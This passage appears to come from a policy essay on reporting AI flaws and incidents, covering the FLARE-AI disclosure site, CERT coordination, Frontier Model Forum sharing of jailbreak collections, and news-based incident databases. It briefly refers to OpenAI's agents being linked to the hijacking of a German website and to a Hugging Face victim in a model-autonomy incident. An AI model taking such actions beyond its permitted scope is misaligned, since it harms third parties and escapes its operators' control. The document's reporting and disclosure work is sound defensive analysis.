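A longer form does not always collect what a developer needs. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they must know the exact version of the model to fix a flaw, and whether the user reached it through a website, another company's product or a direct connection. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text. There is also little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share the flaw, so the researcher has to contact all six companies.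 Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI is a free website that produces one report for many recipients. It first asks three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site refuses to accept the material, because possessing it can be a crime, and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. Otherwise the researcher completes six to about 30 fields. The site then suggests developers, security agencies and databases to notify, and the researcher chooses among them. By default the site keeps no copy of the report, so it does not create another store of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

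One of the recipients is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long handled software flaws that affect several companies. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the centre's experts review the report and, if it seems justified, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the firms that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a public identification number so that everyone can refer to the same problem.

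FLARE-AI opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations at launch. Security researchers had tried early versions by filing real flaws they had found, which exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. Those trials improved the form but did not test whether companies fix more flaws as a result, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

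### Sharing among developers

Developers could warn each other directly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement to do so on 28 March 2025. Under it, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously. Recipients may use this information only to improve safety and security.

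According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the companies have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and improved safety procedures. The forum says this has led to concrete improvements, but gives no numbers and describes no case in which one company's warning protected another. The channel may work well, but the only evidence outsiders have is the participants' own account.

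The agreement would cover some of what happened at OpenAI in May, since model autonomy is on the list. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told the other companies in the exchange. Hugging Face, the eventual victim, was not one of the six, so it would not have received a warning through the exchange either way.

The Frontier Model Forum argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels like its own. It also argues that sharing there should not trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. That concern is reasonable, and aviation separates learning from enforcement for the same reason. But the forum's members would have to obey any broader reporting law, so they benefit from keeping near-miss reporting voluntary.

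The aviation precedent also supports the forum less than it seems to, because ASRS relies on individuals, who submit thousands of reports a month. The railway version depended on companies joining, and very few did. This suggests that a voluntary system for AI near misses should accept reports directly from engineers and testers, even if their employers don't take part.

### Collections built from news reports

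By September 2023 the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, an average of about five per incident. Most of the reports were press coverage. The OECD's monitor also uses news articles, which software finds and groups into incidents.

These collections record harms that no reporting law would have captured. Volunteers submitted 13 incidents in May and June 2023. In one, a chatbot called Tessa gave potentially harmful advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. In another, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the US stock market. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) includes both in a sample of the database's entries.

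The same sample shows why the number of entries is a poor measure of how often things go wrong. One entry concerned Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, which by then had been involved in more than 736 reported crashes. Together, those crashes count as one incident, as does the chatbot. News coverage can also come late. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website about four months after it happened, so a collection based on press reports could not have made the connection sooner.

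### The case for combining all three

In a paper for CSET, the Georgetown research centre, Dixon and Frase argue for mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports from organisations and professionals, and reports from the public. Mandatory systems miss incidents outside the legal definition, and voluntary systems miss those that people choose not to report. The public can report problems that lawmakers did not foresee. One authority would set minimum requirements for all reports, which individual agencies could adapt to their own fields. This would centralise the form and categories of reports but could leave filing distributed.

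New York's mandatory reporting system for hospitals recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state, about one for every 63 events in the mandatory system. The voluntary system asked only for events that caused death or severe or permanent harm, which probably explains part of the gap, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that purely voluntary reporting is inadequate.

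Their other figures are weaker. NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes in less than two years after it made reporting mandatory. But an agency investigates only some of the crashes it hears about, and more cars had the technology by then. New York introduced new procedures to prevent surgery on the wrong patient or body part, and such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but a change that small could easily be chance.

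Several parts of this plan now exist, but nobody has connected them. The EU and California require reporting for the most advanced models. California has a public form, and FLARE-AI offers researchers an early version of a shared one. The United States still has no independent board to investigate AI incidents and no common set of categories for them. Dixon and Frase also suggested an equivalent of the flight recorder to preserve technical details of what a system was doing when it failed. In November 2025, CSET researchers were still calling for mandatory reporting and comprehensive tracking (Mitchell, 2025, *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*).

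### Objections to outside reports

Some reports from outsiders will be mistaken or malicious. A neutral recipient can limit the damage by treating each report as a reason to investigate, never as proof, as NASA does. The recipient's staff can often check a reported flaw in a public chatbot by entering the prompt themselves. They cannot check an employee's account of an unreleased model, because the evidence is in the developer's logs. Another body would need the legal power to demand those logs, just as the National Transportation Safety Board takes over when an incident turns out to be an accident.

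Developers also worry about their trade secrets. A neutral recipient helps because it does not compete with them and can remove identifying details before warning others. But removing a name protects people less in a small industry. Airline pilots send NASA thousands of reports a month, whereas an anonymous account of an unusual ability in an unreleased AI model might point to one company and a team of ten people. Until 1995, NASA's ASRS database left out the make and model of the aircraft. An AI database that left out the model's name would lose the detail analysts most need to connect incidents, so the recipient would have to keep the name in a restricted file.

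A neutral recipient does not reduce the number of places to file. An ASRS report does not replace any report that aviation rules require, and an AI version would leave a developer's legal duties in place. FLARE-AI saves outside researchers work, but it does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office. Sending a dangerous prompt to a dozen recipients also creates a dozen more copies to protect and possibly a dozen duplicate records. For the most dangerous flaws, a researcher would do better to tell one coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center, and let it decide who else needs the details.
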